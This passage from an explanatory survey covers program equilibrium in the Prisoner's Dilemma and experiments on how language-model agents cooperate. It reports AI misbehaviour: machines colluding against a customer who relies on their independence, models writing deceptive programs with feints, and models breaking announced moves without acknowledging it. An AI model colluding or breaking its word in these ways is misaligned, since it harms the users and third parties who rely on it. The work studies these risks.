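A third program, CIMCIC, cooperates if it can prove the weaker statement "If I cooperate, my partner will cooperate." It is also unexploitable, because it cooperates only after proving this, and its partner must then cooperate as well. Two CIMCICs cooperate with each other rather than waiting forever. This is easy to see for identical copies, since the two halves of the statement are then the same. Critch and colleagues proved that CIMCIC also cooperates with DupocBot.

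Cooperation does not require certainty about the partner's move either. In another version, the program looks for a proof that its partner cooperates with probability at least *q*, and if it finds one, it cooperates with probability *q*. The probability that two such programs both cooperate is at least 2*q* − 1, or *q*² if their random choices are independent. If *q* is 0.9, these figures are 80% and 81%.

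Critch and colleagues suggest that something similar could happen between institutions. If two organisations inspect each other's rules and staff, each may find that the other will cooperate once it is confident of cooperation in return. A signed statement predicting that both will cooperate could then be self-fulfilling, even without enforcement. But organisations that cooperate only because they can't predict each other's defection might start defecting as they become more open. This is only an analogy, because organisations don't decide by searching for formal proofs.

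DupocBot cooperates only if it can prove that its partner will cooperate. If the partner's code is so complex that no such proof fits within the limit, DupocBot defects, even if the partner would have cooperated.

Searching for proofs is also slow. The original versions try every string of characters in alphabetical order, and with an alphabet of 50 characters there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of length 100 alone. Critch and colleagues reply that the order of the search doesn't matter. A DupocBot that tries the known proof of mutual cooperation first could finish in a fraction of a second when playing a copy of itself. Against unfamiliar partners, it would need a good method for finding proofs.

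### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot would defect against CupodBot while CupodBot cooperated, but couldn't prove it. The two programs look the same except that "cooperate" and "defect" are exchanged, which suggests that they should make opposite moves. This doesn't prove the conjecture, because the words aren't also exchanged in the system that checks the proofs, so one program's proof might have no counterpart of the same length for the other.

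In November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues solved this problem by designing a proof system that treats the two moves alike. It is Peano arithmetic with one symbol for each move and an axiom that one of these symbols stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which is which. If someone exchanges the symbols throughout a proof, the result is another valid proof of the same length. The rest of the argument is short:

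1. Exchanging the moves throughout DupocBot's code, including in the statement it tries to prove, turns it into CupodBot, and vice versa.
2. Exchanging the moves in both programs of any pair also exchanges the moves they make, because every search succeeds or fails as before.
3. If the pair is DupocBot and CupodBot, the exchange gives the same pair back, with each program now in the other's place. So each must make the opposite of the other's move.
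4. DupocBot is unexploitable, so it cannot be the one that cooperates alone.

For every *k*, DupocBot therefore defects and gets 3, while CupodBot cooperates and gets 0. DupocBot thus differs from a conditional cooperator, which by definition would cooperate with CupodBot because CupodBot cooperates. DupocBot defects because it finds no proof of that cooperation within its limit.

Duclaux and colleagues checked their results in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. They designed the definitions and the statements to be proved, and AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code in about two months. To trust the results, readers need to check only ten definitions, apart from an existing logic library, because Lean has verified that everything else follows.

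The work also uncovered a mistake by Critch and colleagues. They had described a program, DIMCID, that defects if it can prove "If I cooperate, my partner will defect," and they thought it would cooperate with an unconditional cooperator. But a statement of the form "If X, then Y" counts as true whenever X is false, so if DIMCID defects, the statement is true whatever the partner does. A proof that DIMCID defects would therefore lead to a proof of the statement, which would make DIMCID defect. By Löb's theorem, a proof that DIMCID defects exists for large *k*, so it defects against everyone.

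### Pairings that are still undecided

Some outcomes depend on how hard it is to prove that a search has failed. Suppose DupocBot meets a program that searches for a proof that its partner's text is CupodBot's and defects only if it finds one. DupocBot's text is different, so the search fails and the program cooperates. To cooperate in return, DupocBot has to prove within *k* characters that a search through all proofs of up to *k* characters fails.

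Duclaux and colleagues show that this depends on an open question in logic. For any number *n*, their system can prove that no proof of up to *n* characters ends in a contradiction, since there are only finitely many to check. Logicians know that the length of this proof must grow at least as fast as some fixed power of *n*, but they don't know whether a length of about *n* is enough. If DupocBot could find its proof, a length of about *n* would be enough. So both programs may get 2, or DupocBot may get 3 and its partner 0.

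PrudentBot has the same difficulty, because it has to prove that its partner's search fails when the partner faces an unconditional defector. With no limit on proofs, it could use PA+1 to do so. Duclaux and colleagues point out that with a limit, a stronger system no longer helps, and only a longer limit would. They built a PrudentBot that uses the same limit for both tests. It exploits unconditional cooperators as intended, but whether it cooperates with DupocBot, or even with a copy of itself, depends on the open question.

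### Running the partner's program

Proofs are of little use against a partner that is hard to analyse, such as a large neural network, but such a partner may be easy to run. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that avoids the endless loop by occasionally not running its partner at all:

> With probability *e*, cooperate.
> Otherwise, run the partner's program with this program as its input, and make the same move.

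Suppose both players submit this simulator. Row's program usually runs Column's, which usually runs Row's, and so on. Each program in this chain has a chance *e* of cooperating without running the other, which ends the chain. The chance that a chain is longer than *n* programs is (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. The average length is 1/*e* programs. If *e* is 0.05, the average is 20, and fewer than one chain in a hundred is longer than 100.

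The innermost program cooperates, the one that ran it copies its move, and so on back to the start. Two simulators therefore always cooperate, however small *e* is. Howard's simulating program with a limit of *N* steps failed because it defected whenever it reached the limit. Making it cooperate instead would let a partner exploit it by computing for more than *N* steps and then defecting. The simulator has no step limit and waits for its partner's program to finish, so it never moves if that program runs forever.

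To see whether defecting against a simulator pays, suppose its partner cooperates with probability *p*. The simulator cooperates with probability *e* + (1 − *e*)*p*. By the payoff formula for a single game, the partner can expect

1 + 2(*e* + (1 − *e*)*p*) − *p* = 1 + 2*e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*.

If *e* is below 1/2, the partner's expected score increases with *p*, so the partner does best by always cooperating. That gives it 2 points, while always defecting gives it 1 + 2*e*. Two simulators with *e* below 1/2 are therefore in program equilibrium.

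The simulator is not quite unexploitable, since it still cooperates with a defector with probability *e*. Choosing a smaller *e* reduces this loss but makes the chains longer:

| Chance of cooperating outright (*e*) | Average length of a chain | Unconditional defector gets | Simulator gets from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 1.20 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.02 | 0.99 |

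Filan objected that long chains seem wasteful, because two simulators run each other repeatedly to reach a predictable result. Oesterheld suggested that a program could first check whether its partner is also a simulator and, if so, skip the simulations.

Oesterheld compares the simulator to tit for tat, with simulated moves in place of earlier rounds. The simulator needs a chance of at least 1/2 of running its partner (1 − *e*), just as tit for tat needs a chance of at least 1/2 of another round.

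Like tit for tat, the simulator cooperates with unconditional cooperators. Changing it to exploit them would be difficult, because it would have to compute what the partner would do if the simulator defected. The partner reads the simulator's actual code, and it isn't obvious what altered code to show the partner instead.

### More than two players

In a game with three players, a simulator must run both of the other programs. If *e* is 0.1, each program starts 1.8 simulations on average, so the tenth level has about 357 simulations. The process may therefore never end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this problem by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1.

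Suppose *e* is 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.30, 0.81, 0.04. Each program looks for the first number below *e*, which is 0.04. Three numbers come before it, so the program acts as if three rounds had already taken place. To determine the moves in those rounds, it runs all the programs, including itself, on shortened lists. On the list that starts with 0.04, every program acts as if it were in round one and moves without running anything. On the list that starts with 0.81, every program acts as if it were in round two, and on the list that starts with 0.30, as if it were in round three. All the simulations therefore end at the same number, however many players there are.

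A program of this kind can respond to an entire history instead of one earlier move, so it can follow rules such as permanent retaliation and work out who defected first. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, two players can each give everyone 3 points or keep 8 for themselves. A third player can only take 3 points from one of these two and give them to the other. All three get 6 if they cooperate. A player that defects alone and unpunished gets 11, but the first defector gets only 5 if the other defects in response and the third player takes points from the first. The third player must therefore know which of the two defected first, and a program that simulates only one of them can't tell.

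Cooper and colleagues proved that, with a shared list, such programs can sustain all the payoffs that Tennenholtz achieved by comparing texts, except perhaps in borderline cases where a player gets only the minimum that the others could hold it to. But the programs must use the list in the same way, and they treat using private random numbers as an offence.

Without a shared list, each program must use its own random numbers in its simulations. Suppose Alice occasionally defects at random, and only Bob and Carol together can punish her. Bob may simulate an Alice who defects while Carol simulates one who cooperates, and then they won't act together. Cooper and colleagues proved that without shared random numbers, no programs that rely only on simulation can match all of Tennenholtz's results. But their own programs can still match them, apart from borderline cases, in games where each player's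 move changes each player's payoff by a fixed amount, whatever the others do. The three-player example has this property, and so does the Prisoner's Dilemma with the standard payoffs, where a player who cooperates always loses 1 point and gives the partner 2.

### Whether different designs cooperate

Programs that rely on proofs or simulations can cooperate with programs that use a different method, so they don't share MIRROR's weakness. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that DupocBot, CIMCIC, the simulator and a slightly modified PrudentBot all cooperate with one another, and that any two of them are in equilibrium. None of them cooperates with MIRROR.

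DupocBot and the simulator cooperate with each other, and the proof is short. If DupocBot cooperates, the simulator does too, because it either cooperates anyway or copies DupocBot's move. So if it is provable that the simulator cooperates, DupocBot will cooperate, and then the simulator will as well. By Löb's theorem, it is therefore provable that the simulator cooperates, so both cooperate and get 2. DupocBot doesn't have to be told how long the chain of simulations will be, or even that its partner is a simulator.

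PrudentBot needs the modification because it requires proof that its partner defects against an unconditional defector, and the simulator sometimes cooperates with one. Oesterheld's version requires only proof that the partner defects with at least a certain probability. If the simulator's *e* is 0.05, this threshold must be 95% or lower. If it is 99%, PrudentBot defects and gets 1.10, while the simulator gets 0.95. Their designers therefore don't have to agree on a method, but PrudentBot's designer has to allow for the simulator's occasional cooperation with defectors.

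Oesterheld mostly ignores limits on proof length. This should make little difference for DupocBot and CIMCIC, since Löb's theorem also holds when proof length is limited. It is less certain that PrudentBot belongs in the group, because nobody yet knows whether it would cooperate even with itself when both of its tests have the same limit.

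## How much of a machine its partner must see

Few machines will read their partner's full code. A machine may have information only about which company built its partner, how the partner behaved in some tests, or how similar the two are. To study such cases, Duclaux and colleagues gave each program a list of the programs its partner might be, with a probability for each, instead of the partner's code. If the list always gives the actual partner a probability of 100%, the result is an ordinary program game. If the list is the same whoever the partner is, choosing a program amounts to choosing a move.

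### Changes that a partner can't detect

Suppose each player can always change its program's move without changing what its partner receives. Duclaux and colleagues proved that the program game then has the same equilibrium outcomes as the ordinary game, provided that neither player randomises between programs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that leaves only mutual defection. The proof is short:

1. Suppose two programs are in equilibrium and Row's cooperates.
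2. Row could instead submit a program that defects but looks the same to Column's program.
3. Column's program receives the same input as before, so it makes the same move.
4. Row therefore gains a point by switching, so the two programs were not in equilibrium after all.

If only one player, say Row, has this ability, Row still defects in every equilibrium. Column would then get 0 by cooperating but could get at least 1 by submitting an unconditional defector, so Column defects too.

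Suppose Column's program sees only how Row's machine behaved on a fixed set of test inputs. Row's designer can change what the machine does on any other input without affecting the test results. If the real game is one of those other inputs, Column can learn nothing from a perfect test record about how the machine will play. Testing can deter defection only if the machine can't distinguish the real game from a test, however many tests are run.

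However, Column needs to see only information that would change if Row's machine switched to defecting. Column doesn't need to see the comments in Row's code, for instance, because they don't affect Row's move.

### Eight programs with full visibility

Duclaux and colleagues ran experiments with eight programs to find out how much information is enough. Their payoffs were 3, 2, 0 and −1, so a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives its partner 3, instead of the 2 it would give under the standard payoffs. The last column of the table below shows each program's average score if all eight are equally common and can read each other's code.

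| Program | When it cooperates | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always | 0.88 |
| DefectBot | Never | 0.75 |
| TitForTatBot | If its partner cooperates with CooperateBot | 1.63 |
| DBot | If its partner defects against DefectBot | 0.00 |
| OBot | If its partner cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot | 1.38 |
| EBot | If its partner defects against DefectBot, and cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that copies its move | 0.88 |
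| DupocBot | If it can prove that its partner cooperates with it | 1.88 |
| CupodBot | Unless it can prove that its partner defects against it | 0.88 |

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium here, and so is full cooperation. In another equilibrium, both players randomise among CooperateBot, OBot and EBot, and both cooperate 11 times out of 18.

Duclaux and colleagues simulated 1,000 populations with random starting mixes of programs to see which of these a population would reach. Programs met at random, and those that scored above average became more common. Every population ended in full cooperation. CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and DupocBot all survived in 955 of them, and only DupocBot survived in eight.

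DupocBot survived in every population because it protects the others from defectors. Suppose a population is two-thirds CooperateBots and one-third DupocBots. Every bot gets 2 points. A new DefectBot gets 3 from each CooperateBot and 0 from each DupocBot, so it also averages 2. If the share of CooperateBots were any higher, DefectBot would score more than the others and spread.

The results depend partly on which programs are included. Duclaux and colleagues added two programs that each defect only against one particular program, which they recognise by its text. One of them defects against DupocBot but cooperates with DefectBot, so it raises the defectors' payoffs and lowers those of the program that keeps them in check. With the two programs added, full cooperation emerged in 97.5% of populations, down from 100%. The figure returned to 100% when CIMCIC was also included, which plays the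 same role as DupocBot but has a different text.

### Blurring the view

In the experiments with partial visibility, each program received a list of probabilities, with higher probabilities for programs similar to its actual partner. Two programs counted as similar in one version if they made the same moves against most of the eight programs, and in the other if their code had a similar structure.

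The transparency level measures how much of the uncertainty about the partner such information removes. With eight equally likely programs, it takes three yes-or-no questions to identify the partner, so the initial uncertainty is three bits. If *H* bits remain on average, the transparency level is

1 − *H*/3.

A level of 0 means that the program learns nothing about its partner, and 1 means that it knows exactly which partner it faces. At 0.48, about 1.56 bits of uncertainty remain, about as much as if the partner were equally likely to be any of three programs.

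Each program also had a caution level. The program worked out what it would do against every program on its list, then cooperated if the ones it would cooperate with had a total probability at least as high as its caution level. If that total is 0.85 for a DupocBot, it cooperates at a caution level of 0.8 and defects at 0.9. DupocBot can now be exploited, because it may cooperate with a program it would have defected against had it known which one it was facing.

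The table shows the lowest transparency level at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

| Caution level | Similarity of behaviour | Similarity of code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At or above these thresholds, every simulated population reached full cooperation, although mutual defection was always an equilibrium. Below them, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where they kept cycling and both players cooperated about 20% of the time. More cautious programs needed more information. At a caution level of 1, even a tiny chance of facing DefectBot made DupocBot defect, so cooperation required full transparency. Similarity of code was enough at lower levels than similarity of behaviour for less cautious programs, but the reverse was true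 for more cautious ones.

These numbers apply to eight chosen programs and one way of using the information. A program is always most similar to itself, so the actual partner always had the highest probability on the list. A program that picked the highest probability could have identified its partner at any transparency level above 0. The thresholds are so high because the eight programs add up probabilities instead.

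The results also depend on Duclaux and colleagues' assumption that DupocBot can't find the proof it needs against DBot and EBot. Whether it can depends on the open question about proof lengths. When they assumed the opposite, 95.9% of populations reached full cooperation at full transparency. With partial transparency, there was no longer a single threshold. More cautious programs could also sustain full cooperation in some ranges of low transparency, followed by ranges where they couldn't.

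### One number may be enough

A machine can also cooperate knowing only how different its partner is from itself. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies a game in which each designer submits a threshold, and the machine cooperates if the difference it observes is no higher than that threshold. In the paper's main example, the difference between two machines is the difference between their thresholds, and each machine observes it with a random error between 0 and 1.

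Suppose Column's threshold is 1. If Row's is also 1, the true difference is 0, the observed difference never exceeds 1, and both always cooperate. If Row lowers its threshold to 0.75, the true difference becomes 0.25. Row now cooperates only if the error is at most 0.5, and Column only if it is at most 0.75. The table shows Row's average score under the standard payoffs and under payoffs where cooperating gives the partner 3 points instead of 2.

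| Row's threshold | Row cooperates | Column cooperates | Row's score | Score if cooperating gives 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 100% | 100% | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.75 | 50% | 75% | 2.00 | 2.75 |
| 0.50 | 0% | 50% | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| 0.25 | 0% | 25% | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.00 | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Row can't gain by defecting more often, because that makes it less similar to Column, which then defects more often too. With the standard payoffs, Row breaks exactly even as it starts to defect more. Raising its threshold above 1 doesn't help, since Row would still always cooperate while Column would cooperate less.

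Larger errors don't prevent cooperation in this example, because designers can raise their thresholds in proportion. But full cooperation depends on the errors having an upper limit. Designers can't sustain it if the errors follow a normal distribution, which has no such limit. With the standard payoffs, two machines in equilibrium then cooperate at most half the time, for an average of 1.5 points each.

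If the number measuring the difference between two machines is always the same, it carries no information, and only the ordinary game's equilibria remain. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that with a suitable measure of difference, this one number can support the same outcomes as Tennenholtz's comparison of texts, including those with unequal payoffs. For games like the Prisoner's Dilemma with the standard payoffs, they also gave conditions under which the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff. One condition is that a machine never looks more similar to another machine than to its own copy.

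Finding such an equilibrium is harder than proving that it exists. Oesterheld and colleagues had pairs of neural networks take turns adapting to each other in a more complex dilemma, where mutual cooperation was worth −1 and mutual defection −5. None of the 26 pairs that started with random settings learned to cooperate. As long as one network ignores the similarity number, the other does best by defecting, so neither gains by starting to use it. When the researchers first trained each network to do well against its own copy and against random opponents, 26 of 28 pairs reached partial cooperation. The average score across all 28 pairs was −2.77.

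### Similarity as a label

In these games, the similarity score depends on how the machines will play. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested what language models do with a score they can't verify. They told nine models that they would play a single Prisoner's Dilemma with a partner between 0% and 100% similar to them. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but its cooperation fell to zero at higher levels.

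The calculation for Capraro and Halpern's translucent players could justify cooperating here too. If a player believes that its partner would join it in switching to defection with probability *b*, cooperating is better when *b* is above 1/2. Kundu and colleagues built an equilibrium concept on this idea. But two models can give the same answers on a science exam and still not make the same switch to defection.

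Most of the models ignored this distinction. In a further test of five models, Kundu and colleagues named the benchmark behind each score, and it made little difference whether the benchmark concerned moral choices, personality or scientific knowledge. They also presented scores based on coin tosses and die rolls, which only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly disregarded. Even these two sometimes cooperated when the random score was 100%. Kundu and colleagues point out that such a score may be only a persuasive label. Anyone who can attach the label to a defector can exploit the models that cooperate in response to it.

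### Signals of honesty and their imitation

In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, the economist Robert Frank (1987) proposed that human emotions solve a similar problem. He points out that a blush may reveal a lie, but being known as someone who blushes is a great advantage when others need to trust you. In his model, honest and dishonest people play a single Prisoner's Dilemma, and signs such as posture or facial expression help others tell them apart. Someone who is visibly honest can find partners for deals that a known cheat would never be offered.

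This is the green-beard effect again, and its known weakness is that dishonest people can show the sign of honesty. Koliofotis (2021), in *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality*, observes that the model leaves such people out without arguing that they can't exist. In the theorem's terms, they have made an undetectable change.

Frank answered that the sign comes from a complex emotional mechanism, which a cheat could not easily acquire. Critics replied that cheats could instead descend from honest people, keeping the sign and losing only the honesty. Koliofotis defends Frank by arguing that the same emotion causes both the sign and the cooperation, so a mutation that removes one also removes the other. This defence works only if evolution can't alter the two separately, and nobody knows enough about the genetics of emotions to be sure. A machine's designer can choose to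 keep the sign of honesty separate from the rule that picks the moves.

Some evidence also counts against Frank's account. Fehr and Fischbacher (2005), in *Altruists with Green Beards*, accept that people who have met face to face and could make promises predict each other's moves in a later Prisoner's Dilemma better than chance. But selfish players still earned more than conditional cooperators. Gauthier's calculation for translucent players also requires more than beating chance. Frank disputed Fehr and Fischbacher's conclusion, but the finding matters by his own standard, because in his 2005 reply he allows economists to add tastes such as honesty to their models only if those tastes plausibly don't hamper people in competing for resources.

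A sign of honesty can remain useful even when some machines imitate it, because partners can check it. Suppose a cooperating machine meets partners that all show the sign, but a share *m* of them are imitators that defect. If it cooperates with all of them, it averages 2(1 − *m*) points. If it gives up *c* points to check each partner and defects against the imitators, it averages 2(1 − *m*) + *m* − *c*, so checking is worthwhile if *m* is above *c*. An imitator gets 3 points from a machine that doesn't check and 1 from a machine that does, while an honest partner gets 2 from both. Imitators therefore score higher than honest partners only if fewer than half the machines check.

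The two sides are in balance when *m* equals *c* and half the machines check. If a check lowers a machine's score by 0.1 points, 10% of the partners are imitators. If the temptation T rises from 3 to 5, three-quarters of the machines check, but the share of imitators stays at 10%. If instead being exploited lowers a machine's score by 2 points rather than 1, compared with mutual defection, the share falls to 5%. *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013), which models people who pose as members of another group, also concludes that the amount of imitation depends on how much the targets care about catching imitators, not on what the imitators want.

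### When a third party relies on their independence

Suppose a customer asks two machines for separate quotes and relies on them to compete. For the machines, quoting a high price is cooperation and undercutting the other is defection. With the standard payoffs, each gains 1 point if both quote high. If the customer loses 5 points as a result, the three are 3 points worse off overall. Duclaux and colleagues call this collusion.

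For the customer, the thresholds in the experiments have the opposite meaning, since they mark how much the machines can learn about each other before they can cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that people who rely on machines to act separately should pay attention to what the machines can know about each other. Their experiments don't establish a safe amount. The lowest threshold was only 0.07, and under the other assumption about unsettled proofs, reducing transparency could sometimes make full cooperation possible again.

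Similarity is a particular concern because it can lead machines to cooperate without exchanging messages or making an agreement. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents may collude against users or third parties, and may fail in the same way at the same time. Suppose two machines each give a wrong answer 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong only 1% of the time. If they always make the same errors, both are wrong 10% of the time and a second opinion is useless, even though the machines are not cooperating.

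## How language-model agents cooperate and keep their word

Most of the machines described so far follow a written rule. A language model has no such rule to read, so researchers learn how it plays by observing it in the game. Some ask the model to write a program that will play for it. Others ask it for each move in turn, or have it announce a move before making one. A model that writes sound programs may still make a different move from the one it announced, so evidence from one setting doesn't show how the model will behave in the others.

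### Programs written by models

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models understand such programs. They showed twelve models the code of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The most accurate model, OpenAI's o4-mini from 2025, was right 88% of the time. It was still right 84% of the time after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, so it wasn't relying on labels such as "tit for tat".

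That could be accurate enough, according to the corrected version of Gauthier's calculation. A machine that cooperated with 88% of constrained maximizers and 12% of straightforward ones would outscore a straightforward maximizer once constrained maximizers made up about 16% of the population. But it is probably easier to predict how a program treats an unconditional cooperator than how it treats a program it can read.

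In the main experiment, Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model from 2025, wrote the programs for both players. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0. The two programs received each other's code and played ten rounds. Each player then studied the other's program and wrote a new one, until both had written ten. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran this ten times for every pairing of three instructions:

- Maximize your score.
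- Maximize your score without deceiving or exploiting the other player.
- Maximize your score, using deception where it helps.

Another model, GPT-4o, then classified the programs. Those written under the cooperative instruction mostly defended against the partner's previous program and sometimes copied parts of it, but rarely attempted exploitation. Those written under the deceptive instruction attempted exploitation the most, and were the only ones that often contained feints, or code that seemed designed mainly to mislead. Even so, they didn't score much more than their partners. Players under all three instructions scored highest against partners given the cooperative instruction, and those partners scored moderately lower against players given the other two instructions.

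The programs examined their partner's code most in the first of the ten versions. Later versions mostly looked at past moves instead and became simpler, until many were variants of tit for tat. Kimi K2 could have reached a program equilibrium by reading code, but it largely went back to reciprocity, which was possible because every match lasted ten rounds. The experiment does not show whether a model would write something like MIRROR or FairBot for a single game, which has no past moves to look at.

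Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated populations in which the more successful instructions spread. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive instruction, depending on the starting mix. In the Coin Game, players move on a grid and gain 1 point for any coin they pick up, but the other player loses 2 points if the coin is that player's colour. Plain score-maximizers always took over in this game. A program that reciprocates is easy to write for the Prisoner's Dilemma, but one for the Coin Game also has to work out where to move.

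### Models that choose each move

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the standard payoffs to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, the small model Qwen3-30B, and GPT-4o from 2024. Every model played every other and was told to maximize its own points. The prompts did not name the game and gave the moves neutral labels.

In single games, the newer models defected nearly every time, while GPT-4o cooperated about half the time. The researchers then changed the game in several ways. A cooperative move takes 1 point from the player who makes it and gives the other player 2, so the average score is 1 plus the share of cooperative moves. The third column below is calculated from this formula. The last column shows the average after higher-scoring models had spread through a simulated population.

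| Game | Average score | Cooperative moves | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single game | 1.10 | 10% | 1.00 |
| Repeated with the same partner | 1.77 | 77% | 1.98 |
| New partner each round, whose record is visible | 1.41 | 41% | not simulated |
| The same, with the records of earlier partners too | 1.36 | 36% | not simulated |
| Mediator | 1.83 | 83% | 2.00 |
| Contract | 1.84 | 84% | 2.00 |

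In the repeated games, the chance of another round was 0.8, well above the threshold of 1/2. Changing it to 0.7 or 0.9 made little difference. This is consistent with the models reasoning like straightforward maximizers, because both values are also above the threshold, but a value below 1/2 would have been a better test. The models' written reasoning mostly justified cooperation by their own gain, which also suggests that they reason like straightforward maximizers.

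The models handled changing partners badly. They cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record. Giving them more information about a partner's history reduced cooperation further.

A mediator is a third party that moves for any player who asks. The models proposed mediators and voted on them. A good mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. Two players who delegate to it are in the same position as two MIRRORs, but don't have to read any code. Under a contract, players agree on payments that depend on their moves, much as in the compensation agreements that Han and colleagues studied. Neither arrangement depends on a model being trustworthy after it accepts.

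Older models were less selfish. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 cooperated at least as much as a typical person over 100 rounds, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 often failed to retaliate.

### When the last round is known

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) told 25 models that they would play exactly ten rounds. The figures below combine ten games: four versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma with different temptations to defect, and six other cooperation games, such as one in which players contribute to a shared fund.

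| Model | All rounds | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | Round ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72% | 93% | 5% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 78% | 3% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 2% | 1% | under 3% |

Claude Opus 4.6 played much like tit for tat, and GPT-5 Nano much like an unconditional defector. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of the games in every round up to the ninth, but in none of them in the tenth. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after its partner defected (22%) than after its partner cooperated (14%), so a partner could get more cooperation from it by defecting.

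According to Affonso, people cooperate in only 10% to 20% of final rounds. He suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, though he allows that they may just not be inclined to reason backwards from the end. Their drop from nearly 100% in round one to 57% in round ten may reflect retaliation rather than an endgame effect. The larger models played only against fixed programs, including 13 for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Tit for tat would cooperate with only about two-thirds of those 13 in round ten, because it would be retaliating against the rest. So Claude Opus 4.6 may have treated the last round almost like any other, as tit for tat does. Gemini 3 Pro's drop to zero can't be retaliation, since some of its opponents never defected first.

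Cooperation also changed sharply between versions. Among OpenAI's small models, it fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 6% for GPT-5 Mini, although the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 to 57% for Gemini 3. These rates aren't strictly comparable across sizes, because the smaller models also played each other. But the changes are large enough that a designer who has tested one version of a model knows little about how the next will behave.

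### How much the prompt matters

In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment, one model wrote quite different programs under three different goals, which shows clearly that instructions matter. The effect of wording alone is harder to judge. The survey cites a 2023 study by Lorè and Heydari, in which GPT-3.5's choices depended strongly on whether the prompt described a diplomatic relation or a casual friendship. The choices of GPT-4 and Llama 2 depended more on the structure of the game.

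*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that the prompt heavily influences play in the repeated game. Its researchers tried several prompts and kept the one that gave the most consistent results, but other prompts might have produced different behaviour. To avoid loaded words, *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) calls the two moves blue and yellow, and Affonso used pairs of letters. Neutral labels keep a model from cooperating just in response to the word "cooperate", but real tasks come with meaningful words and context. Affonso had planned to vary the cover story and the stated goal, but didn't do so on a large scale.

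### Promises that the researchers assigned

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, told each of nine models, mostly from 2025, that it had publicly announced a certain move in a one-round game. Each model also saw the other players' announcements and then chose its actual move. Across six games, that move differed from the model's own announcement in 56.6% of cases.

This figure includes every kind of broken announcement, even an announcement of selfishness followed by a generous move. The Diner's Dilemma, a Prisoner's Dilemma for several players who split a restaurant bill equally, shows why the difference between kinds matters. An expensive dish is worth 10 points and costs 8, while a cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2. With five diners, anyone who switches to the expensive dish gains 5 points of enjoyment and pays only 1.2 more, since the others pay the rest. But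 everyone ends up with 2 points if all order the expensive dish and 3 if all order the cheap one.

Over groups of three, four and five, each model faced 12 situations in which it had announced the cheap dish and 12 in which it had announced the expensive one. The results of Shi and colleagues work out as follows:

| Model | Announced cheap, ordered expensive | Announced expensive, ordered cheap |
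|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano (each) | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 6 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Qwen3-30B | 5 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

The GPT-5 models always ordered the expensive dish, as straightforward maximizers would. Llama 3.3 broke more announcements than they did, but mostly by ordering the cheap dish after announcing the expensive one. It ordered the cheap dish in 21 of 24 cases, whatever it had announced.

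A promise-keeping machine should order the cheap dish more often when it has promised to, but only two models did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ordered it in 3 of 12 cases after promising to and never otherwise. Qwen3-30B ordered it in 7 cases after promising to and in 3 otherwise. With so few cases, even these differences could be partly due to chance.

The prompts included an instruction to maximize payout but none to honour the announcements, which the models hadn't chosen themselves. The experiment therefore better tests whether an announcement affects what a model does by default than whether a model can keep its word. In most cases where a model broke its announcement, it didn't acknowledge this in its written reasoning.

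### Promises that the models made

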